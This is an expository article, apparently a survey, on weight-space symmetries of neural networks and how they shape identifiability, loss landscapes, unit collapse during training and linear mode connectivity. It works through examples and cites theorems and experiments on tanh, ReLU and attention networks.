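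The poles of tanh in the complex plane help explain why no other cancellation is possible. Poles are points where a function becomes infinite, and tanh(z) has them at z = ±πi/2, ±3πi/2 and so on. The poles of tanh(wx + c) therefore lie π/|w| apart on a vertical line that crosses the real axis at −c/w. For tanh(2x − 6), the line passes through 3 and the spacing is π/2. The line's position and the spacing together determine w and c up to a common sign.

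Several units can have their poles on the same line. The units with the largest |w| on that line have the poles closest to the real axis, and units with a smaller |w| have no poles there to cancel them. So if the whole sum is zero, the units with the largest |w| on each line must cancel among themselves, then those with the next largest, and so on.

*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) uses poles to extend the result to deep tanh networks. Near a pole of one unit, the input to the next layer grows without limit and passes through infinitely many poles of tanh, so poles of the next layer accumulate there. Those poles may have further poles accumulating around them. The number of levels gives the depth of the network, and the pattern of poles at each level gives the units and their weights. The complete output function therefore determines the number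 of layers, their widths and all the weights, up to permutations and sign flips.

The theorem requires all weights and biases to be nonzero and the biases within a layer to differ in absolute value. It also requires that the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit not be a fraction with a denominator below a certain bound, because otherwise the poles of different units can merge into one regular pattern. Random weights satisfy these conditions with probability 1.

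### Removing the spare units of a tanh network

A tanh network with one hidden layer is reducible in exactly four cases. Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), gives a rule for removing a unit in each case without changing the function:

| What makes unit i redundant | How to remove it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its outgoing weight is zero | Delete it | 0 · tanh(7x + 2) = 0 |
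| Its incoming weight is zero | Delete it and add vᵢ tanh(cᵢ) to c₀ | 2 tanh(0 · x + 0.5) = 0.924 |
| Its incoming weight and bias equal those of unit j | Delete it and add vᵢ to vⱼ | 2 tanh(3x + 1) + 5 tanh(3x + 1) = 7 tanh(3x + 1) |
| Its incoming weight and bias are the negatives of those of unit j | Delete it and subtract vᵢ from vⱼ | 7 tanh(3x + 1) − 4 tanh(−3x − 1) = 11 tanh(3x + 1) |

Together, the rules reduce the five-unit network 0 · tanh(7x + 2) + 2 tanh(0.5) + 2 tanh(3x + 1) + 5 tanh(3x + 1) − 4 tanh(−3x − 1) to 0.924 + 11 tanh(3x + 1), which has one unit. Merging can also create a new redundancy. In 5 tanh(3x + 1) + 5 tanh(−3x − 1), the merged unit has an outgoing weight of 5 − 5 = 0, so the next step deletes it.

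If the network has several inputs or outputs, the weights in the table become vectors, but the rules stay the same. A unit is then redundant under the first rule only if all its outgoing weights are zero.

To test whether two networks compute the same function, we apply the rules to each until none of the four cases occurs, flip signs so that every remaining incoming weight is positive, and sort the units by incoming weight and then by bias. The networks are equivalent exactly when the results are identical.

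Random weights almost never make a tanh network reducible, since reducibility requires some of them to be exactly zero or exactly equal. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that reducible networks may still matter in practice, because training does not pick weights at random and may favour simple solutions. The paper is theoretical and does not test this on trained networks.

### How spare units connect equivalent settings

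The equivalent weight settings of an irreducible tanh network are isolated points. Moving continuously from one to another means passing through weights that compute a different function. In a reducible network, some weights can vary continuously without changing the function. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight can take any value, and two identical units can share a total outgoing weight of 7 as 2 + 5, 3.5 + 3.5 or 100 − 93. Splitting a weight this way also creates new critical points of the loss.

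With one spare unit, it is even possible to exchange two other units gradually without changing the function at any point on the way. Suppose unit A computes 11 tanh(3x + 1) and all the weights of unit B are zero. The contents of A can move to B in three steps:

1. Change B's incoming weight and bias from 0 and 0 to 3 and 1. This has no effect because B's outgoing weight is zero.
2. Lower A's outgoing weight from 11 to 0 while raising B's from 0 to 11. The two weights always add up to 11.
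3. Change A's incoming weight and bias to zero, which has no effect because A's outgoing weight is now zero.

Each step is a straight line in weight space. A is now the spare unit, so another unit's weights can move into it. Three moves exchange two units, using the spare unit as temporary storage. Two moves can reverse the signs of a unit's weights, by moving them to the spare unit and then back with opposite signs.

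Farrugia-Roberts used these moves to prove that a path of finitely many straight segments connects any two equivalent settings of a reducible network, and that the function stays the same along the whole path. One spare unit is enough for such a path to exist. The number of segments can grow with the number of units to exchange, because the exchanges have to happen one at a time.

If at least half of the units are spare, seven segments suffice however wide the network is, because all the units can be moved at once. The odd-numbered segments change only outgoing weights and the output bias. The even-numbered segments change only the incoming weights and biases of units whose outgoing weights are zero at the time.

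The seven segments first gather the outgoing weights on the units needed to compute the function. They then move these units' contents into storage, and from there to their positions in the target network. Finally, they set the spare units' weights to their target values.

### ReLU networks have more freedom

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z). For example, 2 ReLU(3x + 1) equals ReLU(6x + 2). Each hidden unit has its own λ, which adds one continuous degree of freedom per unit. Reversing the signs of a unit's weights and bias usually changes the function, since ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z).

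For almost all ReLU networks with one hidden layer, permuting and rescaling hidden units are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. Deep networks are more complicated. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that if the input and all hidden layers have width at least two, there is a region of weight space with positive volume in which the function determines the weights up to permutations and rescalings. The number of independent directions in which the function of such a network can change is therefore at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, and some choices of weights reach this maximum. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights and biases, so its maximum is 10.

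Other weight settings in the same space can allow further changes that preserve the function. For example, ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), so flipping the sign of a unit's input changes its output only by a linear function. If the rest of the layer can supply that linear function, the sign can be flipped without changing the network's function.

In a network with one hidden layer, this requires a coincidence, such as linear parts that add up to zero. In a later layer, it can happen over a whole region of weight space, because all the inputs from the previous ReLU layer are nonnegative. A unit whose incoming weights and bias are also nonnegative never outputs zero in place of a negative number, so it is linear. Take a layer that receives one number h ≥ 0 and computes ReLU(h − 2) + 3 ReLU(h). The second unit always outputs h itself, and the layer can also compute the same function as

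ReLU(2 − h) + 4 ReLU(h) − 2.

For h = 5, both formulas give 18. The first unit now responds to small values of h instead of large ones, and the linear unit and output bias compensate for the change.

Linear units can also mix with each other. If a layer receives g ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0 and has one linear unit for each, it can replace the unit that outputs g with one that outputs g + th, for any t ≥ 0, and correct the outgoing weights:

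5g + 2h = 5(g + th) + (2 − 5t)h.

If the layer has at least two outputs, it may need both units, so this freedom does not require any spare units. Grillo and Montúfar proved that regions of positive volume exist where the network is as narrow as possible and still has continuous freedom beyond rescaling. By contrast, a tanh network of the kind covered by Sussmann's theorem has freedom beyond permutations and sign flips only if it has a spare unit.

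Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, found other ways to change the weights without changing the function, which arise only when layers are combined. A ReLU unit in the first layer creates a fold in the function at the inputs where the unit switches on. If all units of the second layer output zero around the whole fold, the fold does not appear in the final output, and it may be possible to change the weights that create it without changing the function. If some unit of the second layer is active at even one point of the fold, then, except for exceptional weights, every equivalent network must have the same fold. The paper also constructs networks in which the function of each pair of neighbouring layers determines their weights, but the function of the whole network does not determine the network's weights. For a class of networks with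 two hidden layers, known as bottleneck architectures, it gives a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two typical weight settings are equivalent.

In the experiments in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023), the probability that a newly initialized network had none of these freedoms fell towards 0 as depth increased, and rose towards 1 as the width and the number of inputs increased. Width might matter partly because a unit with more inputs is less likely to be linear. If each weight and bias is equally likely to be positive or negative, a unit with four inputs from a ReLU layer has a 1 in 32 chance of being linear, while a unit with 100 inputs has a chance of about 1 in 2.5 × 10³⁰.

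### Invertible matrices inside an attention head

Suppose an attention head compares the query (1, 2) with the key (3, 4), which gives the score 1·3 + 2·4 = 11. If we add the first query coordinate to the second, the query becomes (1, 3). If we also subtract the second key coordinate from the first, the key becomes (−1, 4), and the score is still 1·(−1) + 3·4 = 11.

The attention score generally depends on the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the transpose of M's inverse leaves this product unchanged. The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way. The weights of a head of width d can therefore vary in 2d² dimensions without changing its output. An attention layer with twelve heads of width 64 and tokens with 768 coordinates has 98,304 such dimensions, about 4% of its 2,359,296 weights.

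Tran and colleagues build on an earlier theorem that two sets of weights for a single attention layer compute the same function only if they are related by a permutation of the heads and these invertible matrices. The theorem requires that all the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which holds for almost all weights. Tran and colleagues use Sussmann's strategy in their own proof for rotary position encoding. They show that the outputs of heads with different scores cannot cancel each other, so the heads of two equivalent layers must match one to one.

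Rotary encoding inserts a rotation R between the query and the key, so the score depends on W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where R varies with the distance between the tokens. M now cancels only if it commutes with every R. For example, a quarter turn sends the key (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and its score with the query (1, 2) is −4 + 6 = 2. The same turn sends the altered key (−1, 4) to (−4, −1), and its score with the altered query (1, 3) is −4 − 3 = −7 instead of 2. Doubling the query and halving the key still preserves the score, because scaling both coordinates equally commutes with rotation.

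Rotary encodings reduce the free dimensions on the query-key side of a head of width 64 from 4,096 to 64, two for each pair of coordinates. Tran and colleagues argue that this smaller symmetry enlarges the class of possible functions, and that this helps explain why rotary encodings have become popular. However, counting dimensions does not show whether the additional functions are useful.

Several other common components have continuous symmetries too. The following table combines the attention results with examples from the survey by Zhao and colleagues:

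| Component | Change that preserves the function | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of 100 ReLU units | rescale each unit's incoming weights and undo it in the outgoing weights | 100 |
| Layer of 100 units without an activation function | multiply by an invertible matrix and undo it in the next layer | 10,000 |
| Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, with 100 inputs | add the same vector to the weights of every score | 100 |
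| Queries and keys of one head of width 64 | multiply by an invertible matrix and undo it | 4,096 |
| The same head with rotary encoding | rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates and undo it | 64 |
| Low-rank adapter of rank 8, which adds a product of two thin matrices to a trained weight matrix | multiply one thin matrix by an invertible matrix and undo it in the other | 64 |

These lists may be incomplete for whole language models. Tran and colleagues know of no work that characterizes all the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. Zhao and colleagues report a partial result for deep networks of simplified attention layers without softmax. In these networks, the only weight changes that preserve the function are rescalings and transformations by invertible matrices, some of which act between consecutive layers. The researchers who proved it conjecture that restoring the softmax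 removes only the rescalings, and their numerical checks are consistent with this.

### Equivalence on the inputs that actually occur

All of these theorems assume that two networks agree exactly. Networks that agree almost exactly can have very different weights. Consider

100 tanh(x + 0.01) − 100 tanh(x) and 1,000 tanh(x + 0.001) − 1,000 tanh(x).

The two networks' outputs differ by less than 0.004 for every x, but no permutation or sign flip brings their outgoing weights close together. Both networks are irreducible, although the two units in each are nearly identical. Merging those units as if they were identical would make the output zero for every x, while the true output at x = 0 is about 1, so approximate merging needs more care than exact merging.

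Two sets of weights can also compute the same function on the inputs a network receives, even if they differ on other inputs. For example, if two input coordinates are always equal, the incoming weights (1, 3) and (2, 2) have the same effect. More generally, if the inputs to a layer lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, each unit's incoming weights can change in d − k independent directions without changing its output on those inputs.

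*Parameter Identifiability of a Deep Feedforward ReLU Neural Network* (2023) gives conditions under which a ReLU network's outputs on only a subset of the input space determine its weights up to permutations and rescalings. The paper notes that recovering the weights could help attackers and expose information about the training data, but could also make the network's internal features easier to interpret.

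Some changes to the weights alter the outputs but preserve the loss. Zhao and colleagues give an example from self-supervised learning, in which a model learns without labels. If the loss depends only on the inner products between a linear model's outputs, rotating all the outputs together changes the function but not the loss.

Restricting the inputs can also restore a symmetry that the architecture has removed. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* points out that a unit with no connection to a certain pixel may still be able to compute that pixel's value from neighbouring pixels. Two units with different missing connections can then compute the same functions on the images that occur in the data.

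Two units may need weights of very different sizes to compute the same function. Suppose the second input coordinate is always 0.01 times the first. A unit connected only to the first coordinate can output that coordinate's value with a weight of 1, while a unit connected only to the second needs a weight of 100. Training tends to favour small weights, especially with weight decay, which penalizes large ones, so in every training run the first unit is more likely to be the one that computes this value.

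## What does the symmetry do to the loss landscape and to training?

The loss landscape is the loss pictured as a height above the space of all weight settings. Training starts at some point in this landscape and moves downhill. Because of permutation symmetry, a minimum with n distinct units in a layer is one of n! copies, all at the same height.

Most of the difficulties in training come from the weight settings between the copies, where two or more units are identical. The copies alone do not make training harder, because training has to reach only one of them.

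### Why identical units stay identical

Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which lists the slope of the loss in the direction of each weight, and replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ). The number η is the learning rate. Let P be a permutation of the hidden units together with their weights, so that L(Pθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Differentiating both sides gives Pᵀ∇L(Pθ) = ∇L(θ), and multiplying by P gives

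∇L(Pθ) = P∇L(θ).

So the gradient is equivariant, and each step of gradient descent is too:

Pθ − η∇L(Pθ) = P(θ − η∇L(θ)).

If two training runs start from reordered copies of the same weights and use the same data, their weights remain reordered copies at every step. This also holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step, because the loss on every batch has the symmetry. The same is true of Adam, which adapts the step size of each weight, because it applies the same rule to every weight.

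If two units have identical weights, swapping them leaves θ unchanged, so Pθ = θ and the formula becomes ∇L(θ) = P∇L(θ). The two units therefore have equal gradients, take equal steps and stay identical.

For example, let f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ ReLU(w₂x) with all four weights equal to 1, and suppose we train it by gradient descent on the single example x = 1, y = 4 with the loss ½(f(x) − y)². The output is 2, and the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is −2. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one step changes all four weights to 1.2. The two units get the same update at every step, so they stay identical however long training continues.

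A layer of 1,000 units that all start with the same weights can learn only what a single unit can. This is why programmers set the initial weights at random.

### The subspaces where units coincide

If each of n units has m parameters, the weight settings at which two particular units have identical parameters form an m(n − 1)-dimensional subspace of the mn-dimensional weight space. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, never leaves such a subspace if it starts inside, and never enters one in finite time if it starts outside. It can still get closer and closer to one.

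A simplified version of one of their examples has two units with one weight each and the loss

L = (w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)².

The loss is zero at (1, 2) and at its copy (2, 1). On the line w₁ = w₂ = w, the slope is 4(w³ − 3), so training that starts on the line ends at its lowest point, w = ∛3 ≈ 1.442, where the loss is about 0.02. The gradient there is zero, but the point is a saddle because the loss rises along the line and falls if the two weights move apart. From any start with w₁ < w₂, gradient flow goes to (1, 2) instead.

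With one weight per unit, the line divides the plane into two halves, each containing one copy of the minimum. The subspace has too few dimensions to divide the space when each unit has several weights, just as a line does not divide a room.

### Splitting a unit

A critical point, such as a minimum or a saddle, is a weight setting at which the gradient is zero. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari showed in 2000 that every critical point of a narrow network produces lines of critical points in a wider one.

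If the narrow network is at a critical point and we replace one of its units, (v, w), with two units, (αv, w) and ((1 − α)v, w), the wider network is also at a critical point for every value of α. The outgoing weights still add up to v, so the function does not change. The slope for each new outgoing weight equals the old slope for v, which is zero. The slopes for the two copies of w are α and 1 − α times the old slope for w, which is also zero.

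Adding a unit with zero outgoing weight and arbitrary incoming weights also preserves the function, but the result is not usually a critical point, because a small outgoing weight of the right sign typically lowers the loss.

Whether a point on the line is a minimum or a saddle depends on what happens when the two units separate. Suppose the network has one output and a smooth activation function, and change the incoming weights from w and w to w + (1 − α)u and w − αu. The first-order effects of the two changes cancel. The second-order effects change the loss by

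½ α(1 − α) uᵀGu, with G = Σ ℓ′ v σ″(w·x) x xᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training examples and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss on an example with respect to the output. If the narrow network is at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, there are three main cases:

| Sign of uᵀGu | α between 0 and 1 | α below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for every u | minimum | saddle |
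| Negative for every u | saddle | minimum |
| Positive for some u, negative for others | saddle | saddle |

In the first two cases, minima and saddles lie on the same line. A network can drift along the stretch of minima at constant loss until it passes the end, where the loss can start to decrease.

Minima of this kind are rarer when the network has more than one output. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* that under mild conditions every point on the line is a saddle, except possibly the ends α = 0 and α = 1. In such a network, the outgoing weights of the two units can shift in opposite directions by an amount a while the incoming weights separate by an amount b. The loss then changes by an expression like Gb² + 2Fab, where F is a second constant. For G = F = 1, choosing a = −1 and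 b = 1 gives −1, so the loss falls even though G is positive. The exception is a narrow network with zero training loss, because the wider network then also has zero loss, which cannot fall further.

By contrast, Fukumizu and colleagues show that a minimum of a narrow ReLU network always remains a minimum when we add a unit that outputs zero on every training example. The unit still outputs zero after a small change to its weights, so the change doesn't affect the loss. A wide ReLU network can therefore get stuck at the same loss as a narrow one, although splitting an active unit instead would usually create a direction in which the loss decreases.

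### Paths on which two units change places

To travel from one copy of a minimum to another, two units can move together, meet and separate again in each other's places. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, constructed such paths with a simple algorithm:

1. Choose two units in one layer and measure the distance between their incoming weights, including biases.
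2. Reduce this distance slightly and hold it fixed while gradient descent adjusts everything else until the loss stops falling.
3. Repeat until the distance is zero.
4. Shift the outgoing weights until they are equal too, keeping their sum constant so that the function does not change.

The units are now identical, so swapping their labels doesn't change the weights. Following the path backwards with the labels swapped leads to the copy of the minimum with the two units swapped. Brea and colleagues call the point where the two paths meet a permutation point. It is always a critical point, either a minimum or a saddle with at most one downhill direction.

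Around a permutation point, the landscape is flat in at least as many directions as the next layer has units, because each outgoing weight can be shifted from one of the merged units to the other. If all of one unit's outgoing weights are shifted, that unit becomes the spare unit described in the previous section, and any other units in the layer can change places at constant loss. Merging a single pair therefore makes all n! orderings reachable. The smallest rise in loss needed to merge a pair is an upper limit on how far the loss must rise between any two copies.

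Brea and colleagues first tested the method on a network with two inputs, five ReLU units and one output. A fixed "teacher" network of the same shape supplied the target outputs for 1,000 random inputs, so the starting loss was zero. Merging units 1 and 3 led to the same configuration and loss as merging units 3 and 4, while merging units 2 and 5 led to a different configuration with a higher loss.

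They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 10, 15, 20 or 25 units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained six networks of each width and merged two units in the second hidden layer. In most cases the loss rose steadily up to the permutation point, which indicates that this point is a saddle. In a few cases the path crossed a saddle earlier. The barrier was lower in wider networks, and accuracy on the training set fell only marginally. The conditions favoured low barriers, because the merged units had similar incoming weights to begin with and the rest of the network could adjust at every step. The results therefore do not imply that the barrier would also be low on a straight line between two separately trained networks.

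### Counting the critical subspaces

A single critical point of a network with two units, A and B, produces six lines of critical points in a network with three. Each of the three units must be a copy of A or B, and both must appear at least once, so the possible arrangements are AAB, ABA, BAA, ABB, BAB and BBA. Each arrangement gives a line because the two copies of the repeated unit, such as A in AAB, can share its outgoing weight in any proportion.

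Şimşek and colleagues give the general formula. The number of ways to copy n′ units into n slots, using each at least once, is

G(n′, n) = Σ (−1)^(n′−i) C(n′, i) iⁿ,

with i running from 1 to n′. For n′ = 2 and n = 3 this is 2³ − 2 = 6. Each arrangement gives a critical subspace of n − n′ dimensions, and no two of them intersect.

If the narrow network already has zero loss, every setting that preserves its function is a global minimum, including settings where a spare unit has zero outgoing weight. These add 3! = 6 arrangements of A, B and the spare unit to the six with a duplicate, making twelve subspaces. The subspaces do intersect, because the spare unit can become a duplicate of A or B without changing the function.

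Şimşek and colleagues consider the narrowest network that reaches zero loss and assume that its minimum is unique apart from reordering the hidden units. The reordered copies of this minimum are isolated points. As in the reducible tanh networks of the previous section, one extra unit per hidden layer is enough to join all the copies, here in one connected set of zero-loss settings.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) attributes the connected valleys of large networks to their rescaling and permutation symmetries. Permutation symmetry explains the connections only when combined with spare units, since reordering units alone produces separate copies of a solution.

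When a network has only a few more units than it needs for zero loss, saddles can greatly outnumber minima. Suppose 30 units are just enough for zero loss and the network has 31. By the formulas of Şimşek and colleagues, each critical point of a 29-unit network produces about 6.6 times as many critical subspaces as there are zero-loss subspaces, and each critical point of a 28-unit network produces about 30 times as many. With 300 units, zero-loss subspaces outnumber all the critical subspaces inherited from narrower networks by more than 26,000 to one, provided the narrower networks do not have too many distinct critical points of their own.

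In the experiments, a teacher network with four hidden units generated the target outputs. Of 50 randomly initialized networks with five hidden units, only a fraction reached zero loss, while networks with 45 did so consistently. This result is consistent with the subspace counts but does not prove that they explain it, because the subspaces all have zero volume in weight space and their number does not determine how often training comes near one.

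In another experiment, fifty networks with ten hidden units each, trained on data from a four-unit teacher, all reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Their 500 hidden units were either copies of the teacher's units or units whose contributions summed to zero. For example, 34 had an outgoing weight of zero, and 54 came in pairs with equal incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. The theorem behind this experiment rules out other zero-loss solutions, but only for unlimited data and a special class of activation functions.

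### Why training can pull units together

Random initialization starts units apart, and under gradient flow such units never become identical in finite time. However, weight decay and the noise from random batches can each bring units so close together that they are identical for practical purposes.

Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. If a and b are the weight vectors of two units and c is their average, then

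|a|² + |b|² = 2|c|² + ½|a − b|².

Replacing both units by their average therefore always lowers the penalty. For a = (1, 3) and b = (3, 1), it falls from 20 to 16.

The rest of the loss may be lower when the units differ, but only slightly when they are close. If we hold their average fixed and reverse the difference a − b, the units trade places and the loss stays the same. At a = b, the loss therefore has no slope along the difference, only curvature. Strong enough weight decay outweighs any downward curvature, so the lowest point is at exactly a = b. Ziyin (2023) proves this in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* for every symmetry that acts like a mirror, such as swapping two units. In ordinary linear regression, by contrast, weight decay of finite strength shrinks the weights but does not generally make any of them exactly zero.

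Noise can pull units together without any weight decay. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) gave this effect its name. When two units are close, each training step multiplies their difference by a factor that depends on the batch. Suppose the factor is 1.5 for half the batches and 0.6 for the rest. The average is 1.05, so gradient descent on the full dataset would make the difference grow by 5% per step. But with random batches, one step of each kind multiplies the difference by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 steps, it has typically shrunk to about 0.5% of its original size.

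The result depends on the learning rate. At half the rate, the factors are 1.25 and 0.8, whose product is 1. At any lower rate, the units move apart. In general, the difference shrinks if the average logarithm of the factor is negative. Ziyin derives a critical learning rate from this condition, which is lower when the batches are noisier.

Once units coincide, the noise does not push them apart again. The loss on each example has the permutation symmetry, so every batch gives identical units identical gradients.

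*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) models how these merges unfold over time. In the model, units merge in separate events instead of gradually becoming more alike, and when groups of units are nested inside larger groups, whole groups can merge at once. When 32 units were arranged in a nested binary tree, 47% of runs ended with a single cluster, while the same units in a flat layer ended with two.

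The evidence for larger networks is less direct. Ramachandran and Sra derived a condition under which Adam also traps pairs of units. They found that it held at 50 to 62% of the checkpoints of a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Before the transformer began to solve new problems correctly, a measure of the effective dimension of its weights changed in three distinct stages, but they do not claim that this alone caused the improvement.

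Units can also start out close together, for instance when the initial weights are very small. In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a network that started this way and recorded when each pair of units separated. The separations coincided with sudden drops in the loss, which hardly changed between them. They propose that much of learning consists of such transitions between more and less symmetric states. They acknowledge that most of their examples need noise or weight decay as well as symmetry, and that some of the same phenomena can occur without symmetry.

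### What collapse costs, and how to prevent it

*Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) proves that a network that starts in a symmetric state trains exactly like a smaller network. If two units with m weights each are identical, the network effectively loses m weights. In a test on MNIST, networks that started with some identical hidden units remained stuck under both SGD and Adam, and the more identical units there were, the higher the final loss.

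Their remedy, called syre, changes one line of the training code. It draws a random vector θ₀ once, keeps it fixed, and minimizes

L(θ + θ₀) + γ|θ|²,

where γ is the strength of the weight decay. If we call the network's actual weights θ′ = θ + θ₀, the penalty becomes γ|θ′ − θ₀|². Each weight is then drawn towards its own random value instead of towards zero. Two identical units have different targets, so the penalty pushes them apart.

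The random vector and weight decay are both necessary, because the vector alone only shifts the landscape along with its symmetric subspaces, and weight decay alone draws units together. Ziyin and colleagues prove that when both are used, no mirror symmetry remains, with probability 1, if the original loss has only countably many. For continuous families of symmetries, such as rotations, they give a variant in which the strength of the weight decay also varies slightly between weights.

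Lim and colleagues' method freezes some of the weights and requires knowing which symmetries a network has. Syre doesn't require this knowledge, and it leaves all the weights trainable. In a regression problem with a rescaling symmetry, syre prevented collapse but freezing weights did not.

The benefits depend on whether collapse was a problem in the first place:

- On CIFAR-10, a standard image classification task, a ResNet18 network performed about equally well with and without syre when the random shifts were small.
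- In a self-supervised task on CIFAR-100, 70% of the dimensions of the last layer's output had collapsed, and syre reduced this to zero. The accuracy of a classifier trained on that output rose from 22.2% to as much as 32.5%. The layer before it still did better, at 46.2%, so collapse explains only part of the gap. The symmetry responsible here was rotation, not permutation.
- When a network learned ten versions of MNIST in succession, each with the pixels in a different order, its accuracy declined from task to task as its hidden representation lost dimensions. With syre, both remained nearly constant.

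Ziyin and colleagues warn that removing all symmetry from a model may give it too much capacity and lead it to overfit, meaning that it fits accidental details of its training data. In the 2025 paper, they also conjecture that weight decay and symmetry together limit the number of distinct units in a layer, however wide it is. They have proved only a special case, but the conjecture could help explain why very wide networks still work well on new data.

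### When an equivariant network cannot reach the best solution

The symmetry among hidden units can also obstruct training in networks that are equivariant to permutations of their inputs. In the equivariant layer of Deep Sets, each hidden unit has weight a for its own element and weight b for every other element. With three elements, the incoming weights of the three hidden units are (a, b, b), (b, a, b) and (b, b, a), which are identical when a = b. Since the layer has only two free weights, the line a = b divides weight space into two halves, and gradient flow cannot cross it.

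In the example with w₁ and w₂, such a dividing line was harmless because each half contained a copy of the minimum. Here the two halves are not copies, so the best solution may exist on only one side of the line. Reordering the hidden units alone gives (b, a, b), (b, b, a) and (a, b, b), which computes the same function if the next step adds up the units. But the reordered weights lack the pattern the layer requires, so the equivariant network cannot use them.

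In *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, Xie and Smidt (2025) prove that, under some conditions on the loss, a second minimum must exist if the units coincide on a subspace with one dimension fewer than the space of allowed weights. They confirmed this by training a small ReLU network to match a teacher network of the same form, with all weights except a and b already correct. They started training from many values of a and b. Runs that started in one region reached zero loss, while runs that started in the other stopped at a worse minimum.

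They then took a network stuck at a worse minimum, removed the equivariance constraint and continued training. In the larger space, the minimum was a saddle, and the network reached the teacher's loss of zero. It stopped being equivariant along the way, but its final weights were the teacher's with the hidden units in a different order, so it was equivariant again. Xie and Smidt found that this works only sometimes, and do not yet know when.

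These results may help explain why equivariant networks sometimes train worse than unconstrained ones, even on tasks with exact symmetry. Earlier researchers relaxed the constraint during training and restored it at the end, which often brought only small improvements. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) describes a method that learns from the data how far to relax each layer. If Xie and Smidt's explanation is right, such methods may also need to let the hidden units settle into a different order instead of restoring the original one.

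An unconstrained network can also become equivariant through training alone. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) examines global minima in two learning problems. At these minima, the network's predictions have the same symmetries as the data distribution.

### Using symmetry to find critical points

Symmetric critical points are easier to find because a few numbers describe them. For example, if reordering the first n − 1 rows and the first n − 1 columns in the same way leaves an n × n weight matrix unchanged, the matrix contains at most five different values, however large n is. The gradient at a symmetric point has the same symmetry, so finding a critical point of this form requires solving only five equations instead of n².

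Yossi Arjevani and Michael Field used this approach for ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn from a teacher. They observed that the critical points found by SGD retain much of the permutation symmetry, and expressed these points as power series in 1/√n. They also proved that adding units can turn local minima into saddles.

*A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits* (Liu, 2026) gives a way to prove that symmetric critical points exist without calculating them. The simplest case resembles the example with w₁ and w₂. On the line w₁ = w₂ = w, the slope 4(w³ − 3) is −8 at w = 1 and 20 at w = 2, so it is zero somewhere in between. Since the gradient on this line points along the line, that point is a critical point of the full loss.

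Liu's index extends this reasoning to many dimensions and to other symmetries. One chooses a bounded region with no critical points on its boundary and computes an integer for each type of symmetry. If the integer for a given type is not zero, the region contains a critical point with at least that much symmetry. The index does not determine whether the point is a minimum or a saddle, or whether training would reach it. It covers permutations and rotations but not the rescaling of ReLU units, and Liu has so far applied it only to small examples, including a simple transformer.

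## Are independently trained networks the same apart from the order of their neurons?

Training the same architecture twice on the same data, from different random starting weights, usually produces networks with similar accuracy but very different weights. Some of that difference must come from the order of the neurons, since chance determines which neuron in a hidden layer comes to detect which feature.

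Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that order is nearly all that separates such networks in the loss landscape. If the networks are wide enough, they proposed, one can reorder the hidden units of most solutions that SGD finds so that the straight line between any two of them has almost no loss barrier. The barrier between weight settings θ_A and θ_B is

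B = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)].

At λ = ½, the network on the line has the average of the two sets of weights. If B is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected. This is a stricter condition than being connected by a curved low-loss path, which researchers had already found between trained networks without reordering their neurons. It does not show that the two networks compute the same function, because it concerns only the loss.

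The conjecture leaves out the rescaling of ReLU units. Entezari and colleagues argue that SGD tends to balance the sizes of incoming and outgoing weights, so separate runs reach similar scales, whereas every ordering of the neurons is equally likely.

### Why averaging fails when the units are out of order

Two ReLU units can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose network A lists the unit with incoming weight 1 first and the unit with incoming weight −1 second, network B lists them in the opposite order, and all outgoing weights are 1. Both networks compute |x| exactly, but averaging their weights makes both incoming weights 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

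At a fraction λ of the way from A to B, the network computes |1 − 2λ|·|x|. With squared error on the examples x = 1 and x = −1, the loss rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and then falls back to 0. If we swap B's units first, A and B have the same weights, so the loss stays at 0 all the way from A to B.

Averaging a network's weights with those of a copy in which two units are swapped makes those two units identical, so the averaged network can compute only what a network with one fewer unit could.

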